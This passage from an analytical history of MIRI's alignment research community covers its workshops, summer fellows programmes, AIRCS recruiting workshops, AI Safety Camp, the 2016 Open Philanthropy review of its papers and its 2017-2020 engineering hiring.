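The first weekend shows what a workshop could accomplish in a few days. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if a program did something it will not in fact do. For a deterministic program, the statement that it takes some other action is false, and in logic anything follows from a falsehood. One hope was that the sensible consequences of the action would have shorter proofs than the absurd ones. Garrabrant's conjecture concerned proof lengths of this sort. Eisenstat, whom the roster lists under Twitter,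 disproved it and then disproved Garrabrant's revised version. A newcomer who knew enough logic could do this work because Garrabrant was there to supply a claim precise enough to disprove. MIRI later gave up on the proof-length approach.

### From visitor to staff

Garrabrant got a job at MIRI two and a half years after his first LessWrong post. He attended the first introductory weekend as a UCLA student, then a MIRI summer programme that July. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that MIRI would hire him and Bárász as a result of its fundraiser and summer workshops, and he started full-time in December. By 2018 he led MIRI's agent foundations research.

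MIRI's account of why it hired Bárász and Garrabrant is accurate but incomplete. The summer probably settled the decision, and the fundraiser paid for the hires. But MIRI had known Bárász since the four-person workshop of 2012, and Garrabrant had been sending it results for months. Both might well have received offers without the weekends, though perhaps later.

### Visitors who went into machine learning

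Four visitors from 2015 became well known for machine learning safety research. Jan Leike was lead author on DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modelling and later led alignment work at OpenAI. Victoria Krakovna joined DeepMind's safety team. Owain Evans, then at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, wrote TruthfulQA (2021) with a third researcher. It tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods.

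All four had encountered alignment before those weekends. Leike and Hilton had both been at the Oxford workshop in November 2013. Krakovna had helped found the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, in 2014. Evans already had a $227,212 grant from that institute, announced in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, to work with Taylor on designing algorithms that learn what people want from their often irrational choices. If a MIRI workshop introduced any of them to alignment, it was most likely the Oxford one, which was for invited researchers.

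Leike contributed to agent foundations before he moved on. When two players meet repeatedly, each can try to learn how the other plays by weighing up a set of possible strategies. The standard theory works only if each player's real strategy is in the other's set, but a player who reasons about everything in the set usually ends up with a strategy too complicated to belong to it. Leike solved this problem with Taylor and Fallenstein in 2016, more than two years after his first workshop. They used a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. This let them define a set of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members.

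From August 2016 MIRI also held workshops for people with a background in machine learning, as part of its second agenda. Participants at the first three looked for ways to state safety problems in terms of existing systems. One topic was conservative concepts, the idea that a system asked to make more of something should stay close to its examples rather than make anything its classifier accepts. Another was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a bad guide once someone optimises for it.

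Two workshops on consecutive weekends in the spring of 2017 offer the closest thing to a comparison. On 25 and 26 March, MIRI held a workshop on agent foundations for technical people with little experience of it. Nine outsiders came, and three of them later worked for MIRI: Eisenstat, Alex Appel and Alex Zhu, the last two as summer interns in 2018. On 1 and 2 April, 14 outsiders came to the fourth machine-learning workshop. None of them seems to have joined MIRI's staff, but at least four became prominent elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, Ethan Perez led work at Anthropic on testing language models for harmful behaviour, and Long Ouyang was the first author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained on human ratings. Lawrence Chan returned to Berkeley the next summer as an intern at CHAI.

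People chose which weekend to apply for, so the difference partly reflects what they already wanted to do. MIRI also gave the second group little reason to seek a job there, because the group's hosts, Taylor and LaVictoire, both left within months and MIRI cut back the agenda they had been working on.

The 2015 workshops supplied about as many people to machine-learning safety as to MIRI, and the 2017 workshops supplied more to machine-learning safety than to MIRI. The 2013 series supplied six of MIRI's researchers, but Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who both attended the April workshop, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four others. The InstructGPT paper had twenty authors. Four of them (Ouyang, Christiano, Leike and Hilton) had been to a MIRI workshop, and a fifth, Carroll Wainwright, had received a MIRI grant in 2018 to retrain for alignment work.

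The ideas of agent foundations are much harder to find in the participants' later work. InstructGPT, for example, shows no obvious influence from research on logical uncertainty or the Löbian obstacle. The workshops may have given participants contacts and a reason to take the alignment problem seriously, but it would be an exaggeration to call their later papers products of agent foundations.

A similar shift occurred at a larger event in 2016, the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which MIRI held with FHI over 22 days. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, most of them researchers rather than beginners. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, the workshop on specifying preferences drew the most excitement. Several attendees, including Evans, built small test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a toolkit for training agents by trial and error, to illustrate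 problems such as whether an agent will let people interrupt it.

### The summer fellows

In July 2015, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley charity that teaches reasoning techniques, ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program for computer scientists and mathematicians who wanted to do alignment research. It lasted three weeks, since a weekend was too short to teach MIRI's research agenda to someone who had not read it.

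The 2016 programme lasted 16 days, only five of which were spent learning MIRI's research agenda and working on its problems in groups. Its 14 participants included undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. The programme began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a rest day, followed by a two-day course on the agenda and three days of joint research. After another day off, participants spent three days on activities such as forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI researchers and planning future work.

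That division makes sense if the obstacle for newcomers was how they thought, as Yudkowsky and others at MIRI often argued, but less sense if they mainly lacked mathematics or a suitable problem. Two days is very little time to learn material that Soares's reading guide spread over several textbooks.

According to MIRI, the 2015 fellows programme helped it identify one full-time and two part-time researchers, though its main purpose was to develop participants' skills and intuitions. The full-time researcher was probably Garrabrant. If so, adding these results to those MIRI reported for the weekends would count him twice.

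The programme became much harder to get into. In 2017, MIRI had 50 applications for 20 places. In 2018, when it ran the event as the AI Summer Fellows Program, more than 170 people applied for 30 places, and the share accepted fell from 40% to less than 18%. Plenty of people were willing to spend two and a half weeks of their summer on alignment, and MIRI called the 2018 pool "extremely strong".

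The 2018 programme was more mathematical than the one before. It ended with a "blogathon" in which participants wrote up their ideas. One post argued that an agent which learns values from human behaviour cannot learn values that humans have not yet worked out for themselves. The posts gave participants public work of their own, which most earlier visitors had left without. MIRI's summer interns also took part, including Evan Hubinger, who later co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization". MIRI thought the programme had explored alignment problems in more depth than its predecessors and had started more lasting collaborations. It did not publish a list of what the 30 participants did next.

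### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

In February 2018 MIRI and CFAR began a different kind of workshop, which was also a stage in MIRI's hiring. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day workshops in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. MIRI paid all expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world. It sought participants from communities whose way of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions. The classes covered CFAR's reasoning techniques, forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lay, and possible research paths.

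MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018. By MIRI's count, one participant joined it full-time, four took internships, and "on the order of ten" more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organisations. CFAR staff later put attendance at about 15 people per workshop. If the 2018 workshops were that size, about 120 people attended, and by the time of the count fewer than 1% of them had joined MIRI full-time and about 3% had become interns.

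The ten prospects were a forecast, and MIRI apparently did not expect all of them to join. In the same review, it predicted six to eight new research staff by the end of 2019, including three who had already started. That left three to five more hires from all sources.

*AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* is a participant's account by Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory. Arthur had passed two interviews and a paid two-day programming test before flying to California. Small groups rotated through classes, and participants practised each technique on a problem of their choice. Arthur chose personal problems because "I don't even know how to start thinking about AI problems". Most of the talks were too general for Arthur to say anything concrete in reply. Technical conversation happened mainly between sessions and was often about Haskell or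 category theory rather than AI.

Arthur wrote most of this account after being turned down for a MIRI internship, and admitted that the refusal had affected it. MIRI's recruiter thought Arthur had misunderstood several conversations. He also said MIRI had doubted beforehand whether Arthur knew enough about AI safety, and had treated the workshop as a gamble. Another former participant wrote of leaving a similar event just as confused, though CFAR staff pointed out that it had been an earlier experiment with a different team. Others enjoyed the workshops and got a lot out of them. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, had been to eight or ten and used them to practise explaining AI risk to programmers.

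The workshops continued at around nine a year until early 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. At that rate, they would have offered about 270 places in total. As of 2023, MIRI had no plans to resume them. Its figures for 2018 remain the clearest account of what the workshops achieved.

### Groups run by volunteers

MIRI supported local MIRIx groups from 2014. Anyone could organise one, at home if necessary, and MIRI sponsored 36 of their events in 2015. Unlike weekend workshops, these groups could meet for months about the same problem. The only clear success was the Los Angeles group started by Garrabrant and Demski, which worked this way on the Benford test and published the result. Two of its members had already been thinking about logical uncertainty for nearly a year when it first met. A group of beginners with a reading list had nobody with that experience to correct them.

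A few aspiring researchers then built a programme around small, supervised projects, which MIRIx groups often lacked. The volunteer organisers' proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, called for about 20 participants in teams of three to five. Each team would have a more experienced adviser and could work on agent foundations, machine learning, policy or human values. The organisers tried the format in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and ran a second camp in Prague that October. For the second camp, teams prepared online for seven weeks before meeting for ten days, and each aimed to produce a paper, a long blog post or a body of code.

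In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers later reported that projects begun at the camp had gone on to receive $613,000 in grants. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* raised that figure to $1.4 million. On Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek funding, the organisers reported that alumni had founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety.

These claims come from appeals for funding and are little use as evidence about theory before 2022. They combine every edition of a programme that grew from about 20 places to more than 150 participants, with 40 projects in the eleventh edition. Many of the jobs will date from the years when language models had created far more of them. The organisers have also changed their minds about what counts as a success, writing in an update to the first funding case that they now considered jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance.

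Many participants were not beginners either. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, by a commentator who had talked to some of them, describes people who had already spent "a year or three" considering alignment and wanted to try something more serious. For them, the camp was a way to move from reading to research. One alumnus of the sixth camp later worked at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In a reply to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, this person said that no other formal programme could have brought them into the field. This is only one person's judgement, but it does address whether participants would have entered the field without the camp.

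### What a weekend could do for a beginner

A weekend was too short for anyone to learn enough logic, find a problem and solve it. Garrabrant's group spent six months on the Benford test and failed, and Garrabrant took longer still to pass it. When a workshop did produce a theorem, as in April or July 2013, the participants already knew the necessary mathematics and usually arrived with a half-finished idea.

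Short events were useful in other ways. Participants got quick verdicts on their ideas, as Garrabrant did from Eisenstat, and met people they could keep working with, as Leike and Kumar did. Both sides also learned, without much time or effort, whether they wanted to work together. MIRI had reason to value that because it wanted a close match in taste. But these benefits were far greater for people who were nearly ready to do research than for those just starting. Someone new to theory still had a year or more of study ahead after going home, and no MIRI researcher had time to supervise it.

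Longer stays seem to have worked better. In 2018, MIRI hosted nine interns for about two and a half months each and wanted to hire three of them. But it had chosen the interns more carefully than the workshop participants, and some of the interns had first come through the workshops.

Selection complicates every figure here, because MIRI and the camp's organisers picked people who already looked promising and then counted how many did well. It probably explains a good part of the apparent effect, since Garrabrant, Demski, Leike and Krakovna had shown interest and ability before the 2015 weekends. At most, those weekends can reasonably be credited with speeding up their progress. The workshops may have mattered much more for people with no known earlier tie, such as Eisenstat and Appel, but there are too few of them to estimate a rate.

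The counts could also be too low. A visitor who took a job at DeepMind three years later would not appear in MIRI's annual review, and neither would one who went home and persuaded a friend to take up the subject. There is also no record of similar people who did not attend, though MIRI could have assembled one quite easily. In 2018 it turned away more than 140 applicants to the summer programme, some of whom must have been nearly as strong as the 30 it accepted, and it had their contact details. If it had asked both groups two or three years later what they were working on, it would have had a fair idea of how much difference the two-and-a-half-week programme had made.

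## Judging theoretical work: the 2016 outside review of MIRI

When Garrabrant had an idea, a few people who had spent years on the same problem could tell him whether it was old or mistaken, but a funder had hardly anyone to ask whether MIRI's research was any good. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) organised a review of MIRI's work while deciding how much money to give it. The review left a more detailed record than any other attempt to judge conceptual alignment research before 2022.

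The decision was largely about new researchers, since about $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more of them full-time. Open Philanthropy asked for a sample weighted toward results by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older results that Christiano might have worked on, since he was now advising the foundation.

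### Five results and their readers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all on the Agent Foundations agenda. Three were finished papers: Fallenstein and Kumar's work with a theorem prover, "Inductive Coherence", and the paper on learning from delayed feedback. The fourth, "Optimal Predictors", was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, and it asked the foundation to keep that result confidential.

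Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Chris Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Three papers had two outside reviewers each. The theorem-prover paper had only one, because the foundation struggled to find people with the right background. (That makes seven reviews from eight people, a mismatch the foundation does not explain.)

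MIRI presented the fifth result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who handled the foundation's grants on AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why MIRI thought it would make advanced AI safer. Finally, Dewey and the advisers met for a whole day with the lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, and the executive director, Holden Karnofsky, to compare impressions.

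The four advisers were well informed but not neutral. They had just written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two other researchers, so they had a different approach from MIRI's. Christiano had also worked with MIRI, and he tended to be the most optimistic of the four about its research. The field was so small that people who knew enough to judge MIRI's work had usually either collaborated with MIRI or chosen to work on something else.

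### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the theorem-prover paper, which its outside reviewer admired. Readers disagreed about "Optimal Predictors". Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda. It also thought, with less confidence, that the agenda could do little to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was least likely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

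The foundation compared all the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done in that time. Their comparison supports the view that MIRI's newer researchers lacked guidance more than ability, though the advisers estimated output and did not study how MIRI trained people.

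Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI within effective altruism, thought the comparison harsh because Open Philanthropy had not picked a representative sample. His objection is fair, since the foundation had favoured newer staff in its selection and outside reviewers never saw the result that MIRI considered its best. But Lewis also found it worrying that the foundation had consulted so many experts and was still unconvinced by MIRI.

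Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. Even after the reviews, it felt that someone could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It made a grant partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when few others took it seriously. It also expected MIRI to draw more technical people into the field, mostly without taking them away from more valuable work. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

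The foundation also worried that MIRI was putting off newcomers from mainstream AI, an effect that counts of workshop participants would not measure. It believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and still hoped to double its research team with help from other donors. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, a first-time donor partly agreed with the review but thought more highly of the research than the foundation did.

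### What a reviewer could check

Open Philanthropy had to judge whether MIRI's mathematics was correct, whether it was hard, and whether it mattered for alignment. It asked the outside reviewers about the first two, and about what the results added to the study of reasoning with limited computing time. It left its advisers to judge the link to AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that only correctness had a test everyone accepted.

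The delayed-feedback paper was the main case. Its proof has to show that the best forecaster is very unlikely to fall far behind on the series of predictions the algorithm uses to compare forecasters. One outside reviewer pointed out that the length of the series depended on how later predictions turned out, and that the proof seemed to use information about that length too early. For example, in a coin-tossing game that ends at the first head, a gambler who knows that the game will last ten more tosses also knows that the next nine will be tails, so those tosses are no longer a fair bet.

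The reviewer's second objection was that the proof used a bound that holds for any number chosen in advance, but applied it to a number that depended on the outcomes. This is a little like reasoning that because each lottery ticket is unlikely to win, the winning ticket was unlikely to win. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort and suggested how to repair part of it.

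In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor wrote a note confirming that each step of the proof used only information from the past, and MIRI added her clarifications to the paper. Readers could follow this exchange without having an opinion about advanced AI.

The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not used the simplest standard method, which takes a weighted average of the forecasters' predictions and sharply cuts a forecaster's weight as its errors add up. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's own example, in which each coin is predicted repeatedly. After a coin lands heads, the weighted average almost completely follows the forecaster who always says "heads", although the next coin is just as likely to land tails. A little arithmetic shows that Soares was right.

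The other outside reviewer questioned whether the paper used the right definitions, which checking the proof could not settle. For a fair coin, always answering 50% scores better than always answering "heads" when the scores are averaged over every possible sequence of flips. The paper's difficulty arises when one looks at a single actual sequence. The reviewer therefore doubted that MIRI needed to abandon the usual way of scoring forecasters. Soares wrote that he agreed with nearly all of the review, but he did not respond to this point.

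### How hard the results were

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers how long someone else would need to get comparable results. For the delayed-feedback paper, one reviewer estimated a couple of weeks for a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher who knew the area, plus perhaps a month or two to write out a correct argument. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The reviewers also disagreed about how new the problem was. The second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the first cited work from 2013 that already allowed them, as long as the delays did not grow too fast.

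"Inductive Coherence" got no estimate, because one outside reviewer left the question blank and the other could not judge. The reviewer of the theorem-prover paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and thought Fallenstein and Kumar had probably spent less than a year of combined work on theirs.

All these estimates assume that someone has already posed the question. Soares agreed that the proofs in the two weaker papers were easy, and has said that the one about delayed feedback took less than a week. He was impressed by an earlier step, when Garrabrant noticed that the obvious methods for learning from patterns and for respecting logic interfered with each other. It is very hard to estimate afterwards how long someone else would have taken to notice that.

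Before the reviews, MIRI shared with the foundation an email in which Yudkowsky said he expected any technique people could really use in a safe AI to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long. He thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would find it obvious. He regarded difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject.

Ideas do often look obvious in hindsight, and the definition of a logical inductor is much shorter than the theory built on it. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't include another criterion that a reviewer could use in place of difficulty. Trivial results also have a simple core, so a reviewer who has not spent years on the problem can't tell a trivial idea from a deep one by how simple it looks.

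### Whether the results mattered

"Inductive Coherence" proposes a standard for reasoners that gradually improve their estimates of how likely mathematical statements are to be true. One outside reviewer did not see why its properties were the right ones to ask for. For example, the definition requires good behaviour over a sequence of statements in which each implies the next, and the reviewer doubted that a real decision-maker would care about such sequences. The method is also very slow. Its running time grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has more than 300 digits by the tenth step.

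Soares agreed with the reviewer about the running time but disagreed about which existing work to compare the method with. He was trying to improve on ideals such as the method of prediction inside AIXI, which no computer can carry out even with unlimited time. He saw a doubly exponential method as progress because a computer could in principle run it.

An adviser objected that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. A system that meets MIRI's standard in the long run could also be certain of something false when it has to act quickly. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning. Q-learning trains a program by estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring, and it tends to overestimate. Double Q-learning corrects this, and researchers had shown that it improved modern systems. Soares thought such work was valuable but expected other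 machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

Several reviewers admitted relying on taste. One called the significance of "Inductive Coherence" largely subjective, and the adviser who preferred double Q-learning wrote that the result did not match their "aesthetic" for a deep one. But taste was of some use, since the same adviser noticed that MIRI had a second idea of good reasoning that was hard to reconcile with the first, and could imagine this leading to something more exciting. Logical induction came from reconciling the two.

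The reviews of the theorem-prover paper show that a difficult result is not necessarily an important one. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone towards analysing software that reasons about itself. One adviser thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected future AI to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs. The other adviser found it about as promising as other safety proposals.

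Soares thought the main disagreements lay outside the papers. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a very capable system that nobody understood in a principled way, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. Neither a referee nor a newcomer deciding whether to build on a result could settle these points by reading a paper about probabilities.

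### MIRI's forecast of its own reviews

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. The table gives the chances Soares assigned to good, middling and bad verdicts from outside reviewers, and roughly summarizes what the reviewers wrote.

| Work | Good | Middling | Bad | Outside verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-prover paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | Good |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
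| Delayed-feedback paper | 8% | 57% | 35% | Mostly bad |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers. He was about right on the two weaker papers but wrong about the theorem-prover paper, which he had expected most reviewers not to understand. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer did find gaps in a central proof. Soares considered the two weaker papers a single result, interesting because of how they fit together. He had wanted the fifth paper reviewed to be the work on reflective oracles and players who learn about each other, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a good review.

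MIRI also predicted more broadly that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. MIRI deserves some credit for saying so in advance. But if the prediction was right, the foundation could learn almost nothing from a bad review and had little way to find out that the work was weak. The good review of the theorem-prover paper counts against the strongest version of this claim, since its reviewer saw the paper's merits without a long discussion with MIRI.

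Dewey had long discussions with MIRI and remained unconvinced. Soares later took much of the blame, because he had answered Dewey's questions about which specific failure each research topic would prevent, although MIRI did not choose its topics that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote a summary showing that he had understood several of MIRI's ideas quite differently from how Soares meant them. Lewis thought it more likely that the research was weak or misdirected than that someone like Dewey could spend 100 hours on a good case and miss it. The review doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would discourage a beginner. If Dewey needed more than 100 hours and MIRI's full cooperation to understand why the work mattered, someone reading the papers at home had little chance of understanding it.

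### Dewey's odds

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the central part of the agenda, its theory of ideal reasoning and decision-making. As he reconstructed it, MIRI's case for putting theory first was that designers without a theory will make many mistakes, and that even small ones could be catastrophic in an AI too capable for people to correct. Soares accepted this as a decent summary, but thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work or was visibly misaligned.

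Dewey agreed that existing ideals such as AIXI were unsatisfying, but he knew of no one who had used a complete formal description of this kind to design or fix a real AI system. He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected more from training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. If that approach succeeded, the theory would add little.

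He also saw the small number of AI researchers advocating the work as evidence against it, but he thought MIRI's decision theory showed that good work could go without such support. After talking to a few philosophers who had studied the theory closely, he was fairly sure that it was a significant advance, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for that. He did not excuse the lack of support for the rest of the agenda in the same way, because the foundation's technical advisers had looked at it closely and most had not been persuaded.

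Dewey wanted some of this work to continue because he thought a 10% chance of significantly helping was enough, especially since few other funders would pay for it. But he thought most of the value of the foundation's grants in technical AI safety came from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. Agent foundations had few supporters among AI researchers, so funding it was a poor way to do that. He thought MIRI was already about the right size. For a funder with Dewey's priorities, the lack of outside interest was a reason to spend money on newcomers elsewhere, which made it harder for agent foundations to gain supporters.

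### The fifth result and the 2017 renewal

The confidential fifth result, which the outside reviewers had not seen, was logical induction. MIRI said that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to it, and took this as a sign that they had been steps in the right direction. It acknowledged that it might have explained the results poorly, or that nobody could have seen their importance from those papers alone.

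Open Philanthropy reconsidered sooner than it had planned and, later in 2017, gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had first turned down.

The main reason for the large grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whose research was generally regarded as outstanding in the machine-learning community. The foundation had not previously found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

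Given its advisers' opinions, the foundation was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The new review gave it better evidence that the mathematics was good, so it could treat the research's relevance as a gamble. Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 that the foundation's next assessment would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman chose to have the money go to MIRI.

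It is uncomfortable that MIRI's funding depended so much on one person. In 2016 the foundation consulted four advisers and eight outside academics, but one respected reviewer who admired MIRI's work then did more to raise its funding than their reviews had done to hold it down. This is defensible because the new reviewer was judging a finished and much stronger result, but it also shows how few qualified judges there were.

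### Garrabrant grades the work of 2018

MIRI's own researchers understood the work far better than any outside reviewer. Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas, and afterwards scored what it had published. On his scale, 1 meant "limited", 2 meant "weak-to-modest" and 3 meant "modest". MIRI labelled no other grades, so it is unclear how far 3 was from the top.

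| Area | Predicted | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (reasoning about a world larger than oneself) | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (trusting a successor) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (keeping parts of a system from pursuing their own goals) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

He was too optimistic in three areas and too pessimistic in none. The largest public result in decision theory, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which programs lose utility by modeling each other, received a 2. Publishing such modest grades makes them more believable, but Garrabrant was grading his own team, and the labels don't specify what an outsider would need to see to give a 2 instead of a 1.

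Even with an informed judge, the scores depended on when results were counted. Garrabrant gave a 2 to Eisenstat's result on Bayesian probability but counted it towards 2017, because Eisenstat found it that year, though MIRI didn't write it up until 2018. If he had counted it towards 2018, embedded world-models might have looked better. The score for subsystem alignment was based largely on a paper that MIRI was only beginning to release when it published the grades.

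The biggest complication was secrecy. More of MIRI's 2018 research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so MIRI warned readers that the scores covered only published work and did not reflect its view of its overall progress. The scores may be low because the research went slowly, because the best results stayed private, or both. MIRI registered no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much of that year's work it would disclose.

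## MIRI's hiring and closed research, 2017 to 2020

Much of the research that MIRI kept private in 2018 belonged to new directions it had begun the year before. These grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI believed it could use many more people on them than on agent foundations. It could also afford to hire, because donors gave about $5.8 million in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were high, and just over $5.1 million in 2018, compared with a 2017 budget of $2.1 million. MIRI decided to "grow big and grow fast" and set a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019.

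### Work for engineers

Most modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time until its answers improve. The network may work well even though nobody can tell how. MIRI wanted a different foundation for powerful optimisers, one that people could understand and direct from the start. It also hoped to find parts of thinking that a programmer could make fully transparent, and to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet expressed in code.

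MIRI gave few technical details beyond these themes. Its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions by kind, which lets a computer reject some nonsensical programs before running them. An engineer could therefore answer small questions quickly, such as whether the code passed this check, but judging the research as a whole was harder. MIRI expected most outsiders to see no practical use in it and said the case for its importance rested mostly on abstract arguments.

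MIRI hired three people in 2018: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett. In November of that year Buck Shlegeris, who divided his time at MIRI between research and recruiting, wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, and would probably hire about ten over the next year. In May 2019 MIRI was less hopeful, and thought it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of the year, though nine or ten was still possible. A year after Shlegeris's prediction, someone asked him why only Kmett and Payor seemed to have arrived. He answered that MIRI had made around five engineering hires, some not yet announced, so he had overestimated by a factor of two.

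If Kmett and Payor are among those five, adding Weinstein-Raun gives about six hires, the bottom of MIRI's forecast. Six is probably the best available figure, but it leaves out anyone who joined as a mathematician. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) has no final count, so it is unclear how far short of ten MIRI fell.

Shlegeris attributed the shortfall mainly to having become pickier. MIRI's engineers used abstract tools that made good programmers faster and others slower, so small differences in skill led to large differences in output. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to understand the whole project well enough to decide for themselves what to work on. He thought that with more managers, MIRI might be able to hire excellent engineers who lacked some of these strengths.

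His explanation weakens the case that the new problems let MIRI hire from a much wider pool of people. Within a year of MIRI announcing that it could relax its requirements, its recruiter was asking for more technical skill than he had expected to need, and for people who would do well without much direction. MIRI did hire programmers who would never have suited agent foundations, but fewer than it had predicted.

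### From quiz to offer

Arthur, the former postdoctoral researcher who described an AIRCS workshop, applied in 2019 after reading a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in effective altruism to apply if they could imagine wanting to work at MIRI. Arthur was unsure the description fit, but decided to let MIRI judge.

The process began with an online quiz by Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Two one-hour calls followed. The first covered Arthur's background and reasons for applying, and the second was a technical interview with a short programming exercise. Arthur then did a project limited to 14 hours over two days. MIRI paid for the time, and two hours at its rate came to more than a doctoral student in France earned in a day. Shlegeris said the rate was still below what a software contractor in the San Francisco area would charge.

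MIRI next wanted Arthur to attend the AIRCS workshop before it made a decision. Arthur found it very awkward to be both a participant and a candidate. Some of the people leading activities might have a say in the hiring decision, and one activity was "circling", a group exercise in which people say what they are feeling. When participants had to choose a personal problem to practise on, one of Arthur's biggest was not having a job. About half a week after the workshop, MIRI turned Arthur down.

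Shlegeris showed Arthur his reply before posting it publicly. He agreed that the workshop had decided the matter and that the double role was awkward, and said he wished he knew how to handle it better. He objected to Arthur's description of circling as a demand to be as honest as possible. He also thought he had warned Arthur about the awkwardness. Arthur did not remember this but accepted that it was possible. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president, added that the workshops were only partly for MIRI's recruiting and that she hoped participants would go on to do several kinds of safety work.

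Both accounts are compatible with MIRI having acted in good faith, and MIRI paid for trial work, which many employers do not do. But Arthur wrote that it would have helped to know about Shlegeris's doubts before the workshop.

The process could also end without an answer. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), someone who applied in February 2020 describes passing the quiz "particularly well", after which Shlegeris declined to interview them without explaining why. He sent a list of ways to change his mind, and the applicant chose to work through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a theorem prover. Shlegeris said he was impressed, but two months later he told the applicant that MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic. He promised to get in touch when hiring resumed, but the applicant later learned from a friend that Shlegeris had left MIRI.

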